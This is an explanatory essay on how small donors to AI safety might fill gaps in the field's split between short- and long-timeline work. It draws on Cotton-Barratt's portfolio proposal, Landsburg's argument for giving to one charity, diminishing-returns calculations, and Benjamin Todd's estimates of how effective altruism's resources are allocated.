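# Filling gaps in the field-wide portfolio as a strategy for small AI safety donors

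## What the advice says and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and institution-building that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. The people who give money or working time to it face a problem of timing. Some projects will help mainly if AI transforms the world within a few years, others mainly if the change takes decades, and nobody knows which to expect. Gap-filling is one way of acting under that uncertainty. Someone who follows it makes no attempt to balance their own giving between the two possibilities. They look at how the whole field has divided its effort, and put everything they have into the side that gets too little. The advice has three steps:

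1. Estimate how much money and labour the field spends on work for short timelines and how much on work for long ones. This total, sorted by timeline, is the field-wide portfolio.
2. Decide how the field ought to divide it. This is the ideal split.
3. Give one's whole contribution to the side that falls short of the ideal split.

A general form of these steps appears in *Doing good together*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. It advises readers to list the best opportunities open to their community, work out the ideal allocation of people across them, and then ask what they can each do to move the community towards it. 80,000 Hours credits the name "portfolio approach" to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In a talk to other effective altruists, Cotton-Barratt (2017) applied the approach to the arrival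 of AI. He said the community should discuss its ideal portfolio, and each member should then ask how the community departs from it and what they could do to correct that. In a related argument addressed to researchers, *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) says that because nobody knows how future AI systems will work, different teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of them turn out to be right. Both proposals call for variety across the field as a whole, which leaves a single team or donor free to concentrate entirely on one approach.

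Neither 80,000 Hours nor Cotton-Barratt tells a donor to put everything on one side. 80,000 Hours even suggests that donors who like the same project share its cost. The third step, giving everything to one side, comes from an older argument about charity in general, which uses a few terms that need defining.

### Timelines and the work that suits them

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will begin to transform the world. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord sets the threshold at roughly the point where AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, or has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before then, and events will probably disrupt any that would do so later. A timeline is better expressed as a range of probabilities than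 as a single year. Ord's own median is 2038, but the middle 80 percent of his distribution runs from three years away to a hundred. Anyone with a distribution this wide gives some credence to both short and long timelines.

No fixed year divides short timelines from long ones. Ord recalls that before ChatGPT, "short" meant something like ten to twenty years, and people with long timelines saw no sign of human-level AI within thirty. Now "short" can mean five years or less, and some prominent defenders of long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty. A project that takes fifteen years to produce results would therefore have counted as short-timeline work then but counts as long-timeline work now.

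A timeline worldview is an expectation of this kind together with the work it favours. The word "worldview" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). His *Worldview Diversification* (2016) used it for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs may be about facts, morals or methods, but those that separate short timelines from long ones are mostly about facts.

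Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on how much influence people have over each scenario, gives examples of the work each worldview favours. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now are worth most if AI comes soon. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* adds policy work inside the AI companies. Outreach to school and university students is worth much more if AI comes late, because the students need years to become useful. Backing candidates for junior political office, who may later rise to more powerful posts, and building an AI safety community in China are also worth much more if AI comes late.

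The first step of the advice, sorting spending by timeline, can only be done roughly because a good deal of spending belongs partly to both sides. Forethought points out that a research team funded for the sake of short timelines will still exist if AI is slow to arrive, and can turn to other problems. Doing the short-timeline work now and leaving the long-timeline work for later fails for anything that has to grow. A student programme that opens in 2035 will have missed the cohorts it could have trained in the previous nine years. Forethought likewise warns that people cannot put off all long-timeline work without losing something.

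### Returns, and what makes a gap

The marginal return on an area is the good that the next dollar or hour does there, given what people already spend. It usually falls as spending rises, because funders take the best opportunities first. Economists call this diminishing returns. For example, 80,000 Hours says that in AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the first $10 million probably achieves more than going from $100 million to $110 million.

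Karnofsky estimated that once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause such as the risks of advanced AI, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. This was an intuition from 2016, when the field was far smaller. If the good done grows as a fixed power of the money spent, his estimate implies an exponent of about 0.3, and the marginal return after the tenfold increase is a fifth of what it was before.

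One side of the portfolio is underfunded, and so has a gap, if the next dollar would do more good there than on the other side. If that is true of the long-timeline side, the field would gain by moving money to it from the short-timeline side. Because returns diminish, each dollar moved would add less than the one before, until the marginal returns on the two sides were equal. That division is the ideal split. It depends on how likely each timeline is, how quickly returns fall on each side, and leverage, which Cotton-Barratt defined as roughly how much a year of someone's best work would affect the outcome if that timeline turned out to be correct. If the field reached the ideal split, a small donor would have no gap to fill and could give to either side with equal effect.

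### Why a small donor concentrates and a main funder splits

The classic argument for giving to one cause comes from *Giving your all* (Landsburg, 1997), published in the online magazine *Slate* in January 1997. It considers someone who gives $100 to the aid agency CARE and then $100 to the American Cancer Society. By giving to CARE first, the donor judges it the worthier of the two. CARE's work is so large that $100 makes no noticeable difference to it, so the same judgment applies to the second $100.

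Landsburg backed this up with a little calculus, which carries over easily to timelines. Let U(S, L) stand for the good that results when the field spends S on short-timeline work and L on long-timeline work. A donor adds a to the first and b to the second, where a + b is the whole gift. If the gift is small beside S and L, then

U(S + a, L + b) ≈ U(S, L) + a × (marginal return on S) + b × (marginal return on L).

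For this donor, the two marginal returns are fixed. The sum is therefore largest when the entire gift goes to the option with the higher marginal return, and splitting is never better. *The one charity theorem* gives a short informal proof of the same result, assuming only that U is smooth and the budget is small.

An invented example shows how small a "small" donor is. A field spends $200 million a year, with $180 million going to work on short timelines and $20 million to work on long ones. A donor thinks the ideal split is $140 million to $60 million. If returns fall on both sides at the rate Karnofsky guessed, the next dollar for long-timeline work does about 2.6 times as much good, by her estimate, as the next dollar for short-timeline work. Her gift of $20,000 to long-timeline work raises spending there by 0.1 percent and lowers the marginal return by about 0.07 percent, so her last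 dollar still does about 2.6 times as much good as it would have done on the other side. Bringing the field to her preferred proportions would take more than 2,800 gifts of that size, all to long-timeline work.

People resist this conclusion mostly because they are unsure. An investor who cannot tell which share will rise buys several, and a donor who cannot tell when AI will arrive may want to spread her gifts for the same reason. Landsburg answered in part that U already includes this uncertainty, since the donor's best guess, doubts included, is the same for the second hundred dollars as for the first. Karnofsky pointed out that an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, while nothing comparable happens to a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing. Even a cautious donor, who mainly wants the world not to be caught unprepared, has little reason to split her giving, because the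 world's preparedness depends on the field's totals and hardly at all on how she divides her own gifts. The argument does fail for someone who cares about that division for its own sake. Landsburg suspected that most people who spread their giving do, and that they enjoy being able to point to ten charities.

Landsburg also asked the diversifier to imagine that a stranger had just given $100 to CARE. The diversifier presumably wouldn't skip CARE and give to the cancer society instead, since $100 doesn't change the marginal return. Gap-filling is compatible with this example, even though it tells donors to look at what others give before they choose, because a foundation's $100 million does change the marginal return. It keeps Landsburg's rule about the donor's own money and adds that other people's money, in large enough amounts, helps determine which cause is best.

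The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Philanthropic diversification* makes an exception for very large gifts and very small charities, where the donation itself lowers the return. For example, $20,000 is negligible for the whole field but may be half the yearly budget of a student group. A donor who has met one group's needs does better to look for a second, which can also be on the long-timeline side. The calculation also treats everyone else's spending as fixed. 80,000 Hours warns that this "single-player" thinking misleads donors when others share their aims and watch what they do, because filling a gap may only free someone else's money for another purpose.

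A main funder is in a different position because its own choices largely set S and L. In AI safety that funder is Coefficient Giving, which, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, gives in almost all cases at least ten times as much as any other actor. In an example from Karnofsky, a funder chooses among ten worldviews, and giving ten times as much to one of them does only twice as much good. A tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the other nine. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview therefore does 10 units of good, while splitting it equally among all ten does 14. The funder does less good by backing only its favourite, even if it is right about which worldview is best.

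Coefficient Giving still takes this view. Its *Worldview Diversification* says that it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on a single area, and that the organisation divides its own money because of its scale and its uncertainty. The worldviews it describes are broad, such as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, and both AI timelines fall within the last. So only part of the reasoning applies to timelines. Coefficient Giving relies heavily on the idea that people with different moral values may have no common scale for comparing causes, but two people who disagree about when AI will arrive can want exactly the same outcome. The case for splitting a large budget between timelines therefore has to rest on diminishing returns and on practical benefits such as being able to change course, and a donor with $20,000 gets very little from either.

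### A believer in short timelines who funds long ones

The donor in the example might put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 80 percent. After allowing for leverage and diminishing returns, she thinks the field should spend 70 percent of its money on work that assumes these short timelines. The field already spends 90 percent on it, so she gives her $20,000 to a programme for university students that will show results in the late 2030s. Anyone who inferred her timelines from that grant would get them wrong. A donor who simply backed the most likely timeline would fund short-timeline work. She would do the same if the field divided its money equally between short and long timelines, with the same beliefs about AI.

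The same reasoning can run the other way. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that society might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely, because there would be no time to deal with them later.

A donor's priorities can also differ from her beliefs about timelines for reasons unrelated to other people's spending. According to *Timelines to what?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a median forecast of March 2031 but assigns about 40 percent of "decision importance", the weight a period should carry in present choices, to the years after 2036. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives believers in short timelines another reason to start slow research now, because AI agents may be able to finish it within a couple of years. A donor persuaded by that would fund long-horizon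 research regardless of how much the field was already spending on it. A gap-filler's decision depends on the field's spending, so she needs a fair estimate of the actual split and a defensible view of the ideal one.

The first dispute about the advice is whether each donor's own estimates or some shared judgment across the field should define the ideal split. The second is about double-counting, which can happen when a donor lets the main funder's opinion influence her view of the ideal split and then also subtracts that funder's spending to find the gap.

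## The 2017 proposal to spread work across four AI timelines

In his 2017 talk *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?*, Cotton-Barratt said the community should work out the ideal split of work across timelines together. He argued that not everyone who takes advanced AI seriously should drop everything to work on making it safe, and he thought most people should not quit their jobs for it. But different timelines call for very different work, so a community that wants all of it done has to think about who does what.

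### Four scenarios

Cotton-Barratt began with a graph of forecasts by machine-learning researchers. Even individual researchers were very uncertain about when high-level AI would arrive. To make the range of possible dates easier to plan for, he divided it into four scenarios and asked what would be worth doing in each.

In the first timeline, AI arrives within ten years. That is too soon for a student who plans to earn a degree in computer science and then a doctorate in machine learning before starting research. But people can already make educated guesses about who the important actors will be, so anyone who is in a position of influence, or can help someone who is, may be able to do a good deal. Many others may have no useful way to take part.

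If AI takes 10 to 25 years, the student has time. People can build careers, institutions and academic fields, and they can win over others who may later gain influence. In the third scenario, 25 to 60 years away, many of today's leading researchers will be retiring and their fields may have changed direction several times, so detailed plans are of little use. Cotton-Barratt recommended building slowly and well, both in technical research on making AI systems do what people want and in governance, which covers questions such as who should develop AI and who ends up controlling it.

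For timelines beyond 60 years, he thought that prediction became extremely difficult and that something else would quite likely have transformed society before AI did. The best preparation is then to build broad institutions that help the people of that time understand their own problems. He suggested that the effective altruism community might become one. This approach divides the work between generations. People alive now can start institutions early enough for the benefits to compound, and leave the concrete problems to later people, who will see them more clearly.

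These periods run from 2017, so the first ends in 2027. A student who began a degree soon after the talk could have finished a doctorate by 2026. Toby Ord's median of 2038 falls in the second scenario, counting from either 2017 or 2026.

### From the likeliest scenario to a shared portfolio

Cotton-Barratt said that most reasonable people he knew gave all four scenarios some real probability. He thought that ignoring timelines and doing whatever seems good would miss the best opportunities, because people notice some of them only when they picture a particular situation. For example, someone who imagines AI arriving in five years might think to ask the people likely to be involved what help they need.

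Another response, betting on the most likely timeline, ignores how much good the work would do if each timeline came true. Suppose one timeline has a 60 percent chance and another 30 percent, but a year of work would do four times as much good in the second. Work on the second is then worth twice as much in expectation.

That suggests multiplying likelihood by leverage and working on whichever scenario has the highest product. Cotton-Barratt had put almost the same rule on a slide in January 2017, in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (2017), where the relative value of two kinds of work is the odds ratio times the leverage ratio. In the later talk he still saw some merit in the rule but warned against using it naively, because leverage varies. It falls as people take the best opportunities, and one person may have several opportunities on each timeline, some much better than others.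 The rule should in theory lead to the right result if everyone recalculated as others acted, but if everyone applied it only once, with the same estimates, they would all choose the same scenario.

He proposed a shared portfolio instead. The community would decide what it should look like by discussing how likely each scenario is, how much leverage people have over it and how quickly returns diminish. Members would then correct any departures from the agreed portfolio. He wanted the discussion to be collective because a group that shares its information can probably reach better estimates than its members would alone. For the same reason, he asked people to be open about where their beliefs come from. Someone who believes something mainly because the researcher Carl Shulman wrote it in a blog post should say so, since others might otherwise count ten people repeating his estimate as ten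 independent estimates.

Cotton-Barratt thought most individual projects should still have one main scenario in mind, and perhaps a person's whole body of work should too. In *AMA Owen Cotton-Barratt RSP Director*, an online question-and-answer session, he said the Research Scholars Programme, which he directed, aimed mostly at the scenario about 40 years away, with the one about 15 years away as a significant secondary target. But he thought a project should avoid doing harm in the other scenarios. He said it would be a terrible idea to tell everyone to panic because AI is definitely coming in five years, partly because AI might really be 25 years away, and after 15 years many people would remember the false alarm and stop listening.

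The talk gave no probabilities for the four scenarios, no ideal share of work for each, and no procedure for settling disagreements about them. Two community members could leave the same discussion with different ideal splits, and each would then try to shift the community's work toward their own.

### The ideal split as a formula

A mathematical version of the proposal needs an assumption about how fast returns diminish. One option, from Cotton-Barratt's other research, is that the good done grows with the logarithm of the resources spent, so every doubling adds the same amount. If nobody knows whether a problem will take a million dollars or a billion, each doubling of effort has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. Cotton-Barratt argued that whole research areas tend to behave similarly, citing new drugs in the United States, where approvals have accumulated at a roughly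 steady rate while research spending grew exponentially.

Let timeline *i* have probability pᵢ and leverage kᵢ, and let xᵢ be what the field spends on it. Apart from a constant, the expected good done by the whole field is

p₁k₁ ln x₁ + p₂k₂ ln x₂ + …

The marginal return on a timeline is the derivative of its own term:

marginal return on *i* = pᵢkᵢ / xᵢ

At the ideal split these returns are equal, so spending on each timeline is proportional to pᵢkᵢ, which gives

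ideal share of *i* = pᵢkᵢ / (p₁k₁ + p₂k₂ + …)

Large funders reason similarly about other choices. Open Philanthropy's *Exploring Cause Prioritization in the Journal of Economic Perspectives* (2024) names equalising marginal returns as one of two key frameworks in its work on global health and wellbeing.

Leverage here has to mean how much a unit of work would improve the outcome if every timeline received the same spending. If the estimate of leverage is already lower because a timeline is crowded, dividing it by xᵢ counts the crowding twice.

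Suppose short timelines have a 40 percent chance and long ones 60 percent, and work has 1.5 times as much leverage if timelines are short. Multiplying likelihood by leverage gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for short timelines and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for long ones, so the ideal split is 50:50. Now suppose the field actually spends 70 percent of its money on short timelines and 30 percent on long ones. Marginal returns are then in the ratio 0.6/70 to 0.6/30, so a dollar for long timelines does 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as much good as a dollar for short ones. Under the January formula, with the same leverage figure, the two dollars would have been rated equally, because odds of 2 to 3 multiplied by leverage of 1.5 equal 1. The field as a whole can divide its budget in proportion to likelihood times leverage, but a donor has to divide that product by what the field already spends on each timeline.

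The figure of 2.3 assumes logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt expected the logarithmic rule to fail at the very start and very end of a field, and cited a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one in new fields. That paper counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. If returns follow a square root, the dollar for long timelines does only about 1.5 times as much good. AI safety was a very young field in 2017, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

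Other curves are possible too. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the quality of opportunities follows a power law, with a few excellent and many mediocre, marginal returns also fall as a power of spending. It reports that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to grantmaking as logarithmic, but in 2021 used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which evaluates charities. With that curve, the advantage in the example shrinks to about 1.4. Cotton-Barratt commented on the post that he still felt drawn to his own model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but that a power law might suit opportunities to fund research, since there could be lots of mediocre research to fund.

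None of this changes the ideal split in the example, because the two products are equal. If their ratio were 60:40, the ideal split would also be 60:40 with logarithmic returns, but about 69:31 with square-root returns. The more slowly returns diminish, the more the field should concentrate its budget. If returns did not diminish at all, the whole budget should go to the timeline with the highest product, which is the rule that Cotton-Barratt warned against.

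### When the underfunded side is the better buy

A donor filling gaps needs to know only which timeline is below its ideal share of funding. With two timelines, that one has the higher marginal return whatever the exact shape of the returns curves, as long as returns diminish on both sides. At the ideal split, the marginal returns are equal. If some money then moves from long timelines to short ones, work on long timelines loses its least valuable projects first, so the next dollar there would fund something better than the marginal project at the ideal split. The next dollar for short timelines would fund something worse.

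With four timelines, the same test separates the underfunded from the overfunded, but it does not show which underfunded timeline to fund first. Suppose the ideal shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, from the nearest timeline to the most distant, and the actual shares are 55, 20, 23 and 2 percent. The second timeline is ten points short and the fourth is eight points short. With logarithmic returns, a dollar for the second does 1.5 times as much good as it would at the ideal split, and a dollar for the fourth does five times as much, so the fourth is the better choice even though its gap is smaller.

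All of this assumes that donors share one goal, so that a dollar from any of them counts the same. It also assumes that money spent on one timeline does nothing for the other, which is false for work that helps in both. In the 70:30 example, suppose every dollar spent on short timelines also does as much for a long-timeline world as 29 cents of long-timeline money. Giving to long timelines then has no advantage. With any greater overlap, short timelines are the better choice, even though they already receive 70 percent of the money.

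The calculation also assumes that other people's spending stays fixed, so it fails if the main funder cuts its long-timeline budget whenever small donors give more to long-timeline work.

Then there is the question of which spending to count. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt built two models to compare work for AI that comes within 20 years with work for AI that comes 20 to 70 years from now. In the first, the marginal return depends on all the resources that a problem will receive before its deadline, including future ones:

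value of soon work / value of later work = (probability ratio) × (relevance ratio) × (total resources for later / total resources for soon)

Relevance here means how useful present work is compared with work done just before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem as to the later one, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios makes present work on the soon problem about three times as valuable as present work on the later one.

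The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1 percent higher from then on. Only past work then matters, and by the median estimate the later problem had received three times as much. This time the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes later work roughly one and a half times as valuable. Each model rests on an extreme assumption about growth, and Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between them. He also warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

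A donor who compares current budgets, as in the 70:30 example, uses reasoning closer to the second model. If she expects long-timeline work to receive far more money in later years whatever she does now, the current split makes it look more neglected than it is. She could account for this in her estimate of leverage, but she would then have to remember that she had done so.

### How 80,000 Hours generalised the idea

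Cotton-Barratt was writing for people choosing among AI timelines, and 80,000 Hours applied the same thinking to every problem its readers might work on. Its first attempt, *The value of coordination* (2016), contrasted a "single-player" view of doing good with a "multiplayer" one. According to the article, treating other people's plans as fixed worked well in the early days of effective altruism but stops working in a community of thousands who change their plans in response to each other.

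*Doing good together*, the guide that replaced it, sets out a three-step portfolio approach. 80,000 Hours counts an opportunity among the community's best if it is above a "community bar", the minimum standard for being worth doing. Because returns diminish, several areas end up about equally good places for the next person. An individual therefore looks for the opportunity above the bar that others are neglecting most, rather than the one that is best in general.

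The two approaches differ on the value of taking a job. Suppose Amy takes a post that Bob would otherwise have filled almost as well. On a single-player view, she has achieved very little. But Bob is now free to do something else, and if he shares her aims, that probably has considerable value too. 80,000 Hours places real communities between one extreme where nobody responds to anyone else, which makes single-player reasoning correct, and another where everybody is willing to swap into any job above the bar.

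Gap-filling combines the portfolio and single-player approaches. It takes the ideal split from the portfolio approach, but the calculation that a dollar for long timelines does 2.3 times as much good is single-player, because it holds everyone else's spending fixed. The two approaches lead to the same advice if the donor is too small for others to notice, or if the others have no interest in reacting. 80,000 Hours accepts that treating others as fixed is reasonable in those circumstances.

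The guide gives a rough ideal allocation across problem areas, with 40 percent of the community's resources in the most effective one, but says its figures could easily change by ten points or more. In the 70:30 example, long timelines would still be underfunded if the ideal split were 60:40 instead of 50:50. The same ten-point shift would reverse the advice for a field split 55:45.

### Comparative advantage

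Cotton-Barratt told each member to also ask what their comparative advantage was. He explained the idea with Harry, Hermione and Ron from the Harry Potter novels, who have three tasks to share. Hermione is best at all three but can only do one, so the problem is to match people to tasks in a way that gets them all done reasonably well.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives a numerical example of a case like this. Carlie would produce 2 units of good in research and 7 in outreach, while Dave would produce 1 in research and 4 in outreach. If outreach has room for both of them, both should go there, for a total of 11 units. But if returns diminish so sharply that a second person in either role adds nothing, the best arrangement is Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, which produces 7 + 1 = 8 units, compared with 2 + 4 = 6 the other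 way round. Dave should do research even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than he is at research, because he gives up only 3 units by leaving outreach, while she would give up 5.

Likewise, if a field has too few people working on long timelines, the people who should move are those who lose the least by leaving short-timeline work, even if others would be better at long-timeline work. A researcher who is three times as productive on short timelines as on long ones should stay, because in the 70:30 example the gap makes long-timeline work only 2.3 times as valuable.

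Comparative advantage also affects who should donate. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, a community has thirty Carlies and thirty Daves, and each person doing direct work costs $2. Each Carlie can either produce 3 units of direct work or earn and donate $4, while each Dave can either produce 1 unit or donate $2. If all the Daves earn money, their $60 pays for every Carlie to do direct work, which produces 90 units. If twenty Carlies earn money instead, their $80 pays for the other forty people, who produce only 60 units. The Daves should therefore be the donors, even though each Carlie could give twice as much.

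These results depend on people responding to one another. If Dave will work in outreach no matter what, Carlie adds nothing there and should do research. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests starting with the option that looks best when others' choices are fixed, then adjusting it if there is good evidence about what others would do. It also suspects that comparative advantage matters less in a large population, where one more person barely changes the returns. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* is more sceptical, finding that situations like Carlie and Dave's are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them.

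The idea matters less for money, because a dollar buys the same thing whoever gives it. But donors differ in what they know, and 80,000 Hours suggests that they specialise and share what they learn. Someone who has spent years around university programmes can probably tell a good one from a bad one. If she knows nothing about policy work inside AI companies, she may do better to keep funding students even when that policy work is slightly more underfunded.

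## Benjamin Todd's comparison of actual and ideal allocations

The fullest published attempt to carry out these steps covers all of effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated what the movement spent on each cause in 2019, compared that with what a group of leaders thought it should spend, and looked for the largest differences.

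Todd compares causes such as global poverty and animal welfare. He puts all work on AI in one row, whatever timeline it assumes, so the comparison gives no split between timelines. The figures are also seven years old. But a donor who wanted to compare timelines in the same way would face the same choices Todd did, and several of those choices change the answer.

### Counting the money and the people

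Todd estimated the movement's funding at $416 million a year. About $260 million came from Open Philanthropy. He averaged its grants over 2017 to 2019 because many of them cover three years or more, so a single year can mislead. Another $100 million came from other donors to charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell had tracked $80 million of this and thought it had missed the other $20 million.

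Much of the rest was guesswork. Todd estimated that other donors gave $30 million to long-term causes and to building the movement, based on a rough tally of the medium-sized donors he knew about. He estimated animal welfare funding from outside Open Philanthropy at $23 million by assuming that donors in general favoured animals as much as donors to the movement's own funds did. Overall, global health received 44 percent of the money, farm animal welfare 13 percent, and AI and biosecurity 10 percent each.

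For labour, Todd used the 2019 EA Survey, which asked people which causes they were working on. Among the most engaged respondents, 18 percent of the answers were AI and 6 percent were global poverty. He applied these shares to an estimated 2,357 highly engaged people and valued each person's work at $100,000 a year. That added $236 million, for a total of $652 million.

The headcount is not very reliable. Todd originally wrote that about 2,300 people had rated their engagement 5 out of 5, but he added a correction in October 2021 saying that the figure covered those who answered 4 or 5. The table still labels them all as 5s. The survey may also have included people whose jobs had little to do with the movement. Mental health and near-term climate work made up 12 percent of the answers but received less than 1 percent of the money, and one commenter suspected that some of these respondents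 were practising psychologists.

### Percentage points and ratios

Todd based the ideal allocation on a survey of people who attended the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting. The organisers had not officially released the results, so he published a summary. The table below shows the six areas to which attendees gave the largest shares. "Meta" means building the movement, comparing causes and promoting rational thinking. Broad longtermism is work that tries to improve the long-run future by general means, such as better decision-making in institutions. The last two columns are calculated from Todd's figures.

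| Area | Ideal share | Actual share | Ideal minus actual, in points | Ideal divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% | +15 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 23% | 17% | +6 | 1.4 |
| Broad longtermism | 9% | 1% | +8 | 9 |
| Biosecurity | 9% | 8% | +1 | 1.1 |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% | −21 | 0.3 |
| Animal welfare | 8% | 12% | −4 | 0.7 |

AI had the largest gap in percentage points, but Todd singled out broad longtermism, where spending was too low by "a factor of nine". The ratio of ideal to actual spending is the better guide for a small donor because, with logarithmic returns, it gives the relative value of the next dollar in each area. Someone who accepted the leaders' ideal should therefore have expected the next dollar for broad longtermism to do about four times as much good as one for AI, and 30 times as much as one for global poverty. With square-root returns, it would do only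 about twice as much good as one for AI. The areas rank in the same order as long as the same curve applies to all of them.

The gap in points shows how much money the movement would have to shift. To reach the ideal, AI needed another $98 million a year and broad longtermism about $52 million. This gap matters to a main funder because its own grants change the ratios. With logarithmic returns, about $21 million more for broad longtermism would have lowered its marginal return to AI's level, and further money should then have gone to both.

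But the factor of nine is sensitive to small errors in the actual share, because it comes from dividing by only 1 percent. Todd knew of no donor who gave broad longtermism more than $1 million a year, and he estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on it. If 100 people worked on it at $100,000 each, its share would be about 1.5 percent and the ratio would be six. Todd later conceded that the share might be higher than he had suggested, though he still expected it to be under 3 percent. The leaders also disagreed about the ideal share. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 5 to 14 percent. With an ideal share of 5 percent and an actual share of 3 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.7, and AI would be more underfunded than broad longtermism.

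The same curve also probably doesn't apply to an area with almost no organisations. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns in altruistic work than among firms in a market, and that returns may sometimes increase. If a new area needs a certain number of people before it achieves anything, the first dollars spent on it may do very little. Todd himself thought the main aim of grants and careers in broad longtermism should be to find out whether it contained an issue worth funding much more heavily. That supports funding some exploration, but not the much stronger claim that every dollar would do four times as much good as it would in AI.

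### What a year of work is worth

Todd warned that his figure of $100,000 for a year of labour could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. One commenter proposed about $400,000, arguing that the movement was shorter of talent than of money. They guessed that more than 20 people in direct work could each earn over $10 million a year if they tried to earn as much as possible and give it away, and presumed that their present work was worth more than that.

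At $400,000, the same 2,357 people are worth $943 million a year, and labour rises from 36 percent of the movement's resources to 69 percent. The shares change as follows:

| Area | Ideal share | Actual, labour at $100,000 | Actual, labour at $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28% | 13% | 16% |
| Meta | 23% | 17% | 28% |
| Global poverty | 9% | 30% | 18% |

Meta work goes from underfunded to overfunded because, although it receives only $26 million of funding, the work of its 885 people is now valued at $354 million. AI remains well short of its ideal allocation. Global poverty still receives too much, but the excess is less than half what it was.

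AI would stay underfunded at any value of labour. It had 10 percent of the money and 18 percent of the people, so its combined share must lie between those figures, below the 28 percent the leaders wanted. Meta had 6 percent of the money and 38 percent of the people, and its ideal share was 23 percent, so the result depends on the value of labour. Meta changes from underfunded to overfunded when a year of one person's work is worth a little over $200,000. Global poverty would remain overfunded until a year of work was worth about $1.9 million, which is beyond even the tenfold error Todd allowed for.

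Todd found the commenter's guess about high earners plausible, but he thought the right comparison was with the whole group of highly engaged people, who might on average give several times less than those doing direct work. Another reader objected to the headcount because many people who listed movement-building were volunteers running local groups part-time. This reader estimated the meta workforce at about 450 full-time equivalents. If each is valued at $400,000, meta's share falls back to 17 percent, Todd's original figure.

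Todd mostly preferred to look at money and people separately. That suits a donor better, since she has only money to offer and an area can be short of people but not money, or the reverse. Biosecurity, for example, had 10 percent of the funding but only 4 percent of the people. A donor worried about the shortage of people could pay for recruitment, or invest her money and give it once there were enough people to use it.

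### Who set the ideal

Critics had already objected to a similar survey from 2019, whose results Todd considered very close to those of 2020. It went to people invited to the EA Leaders Forum, 33 of whom answered, including six from Open Philanthropy and four from the Future of Humanity Institute. In the discussion of *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, one critic estimated that about half of the respondents worked in London and 30 percent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Organisations focused on global poverty were notably missing. Another commenter pointed out that people tend to want more resources for the causes they work on, so whoever chooses the invitees strongly influences the result.

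The staff member who wrote up that survey agreed that the event leaned towards longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. He put little weight on the figures for individual causes because most participants had probably answered very quickly, but he thought the data could still show extremes, such as a cause that most leaders would give nothing. The 2020 meeting, from which Todd took his ideal allocation, had an even higher concentration of staff from longtermist organisations.

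Todd had defended the leaders' priorities in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* (Todd, 2020). He compared the 2019 leaders' ideal allocation with the answers of about 450 people who rated their engagement 5 out of 5 in the EA Survey. The leaders wanted 54 percent of resources to go to longtermist causes, 20 percent to meta work and 24 percent to near-term causes. Among the highly engaged respondents, 48 percent named a longtermist cause as the most important, 28 percent named meta work and 24 percent a near-term cause. When he included people who answered 4, the longtermist share fell to 43 percent. Those who answered 3 most often chose global poverty (30 percent) and climate change (20 percent). Todd concluded that the leaders represented the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people, and that the real divide was between this core and everyone else.

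The two surveys asked different questions, as Todd acknowledged. If every member of a group wanted 30 percent of resources to go to AI and less to any other cause, all of them would name AI as the top cause, and treating their answers as an ideal allocation would give AI 100 percent. Close agreement between the two sets of figures is therefore weak evidence that the groups wanted the same split.

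Circularity was also a problem, because the survey defined high engagement partly by jobs at EA organisations, which may be hard to get for someone who rejects longtermism. Todd tried to avoid this by looking at users of the EA Forum, whose views were also similar to the leaders'. A commenter replied that people who disagreed with the movement's direction might have drifted away, leaving a core that agreed with its leaders. Data going back to 2017 showed that many respondents had switched to longtermist causes, but could not rule out earlier departures. Another commenter seemed to have changed their mind, but had in fact remained agnostic and put the community's preferences ahead of their own. If many respondents did the same, their agreement with the leaders adds little independent support.

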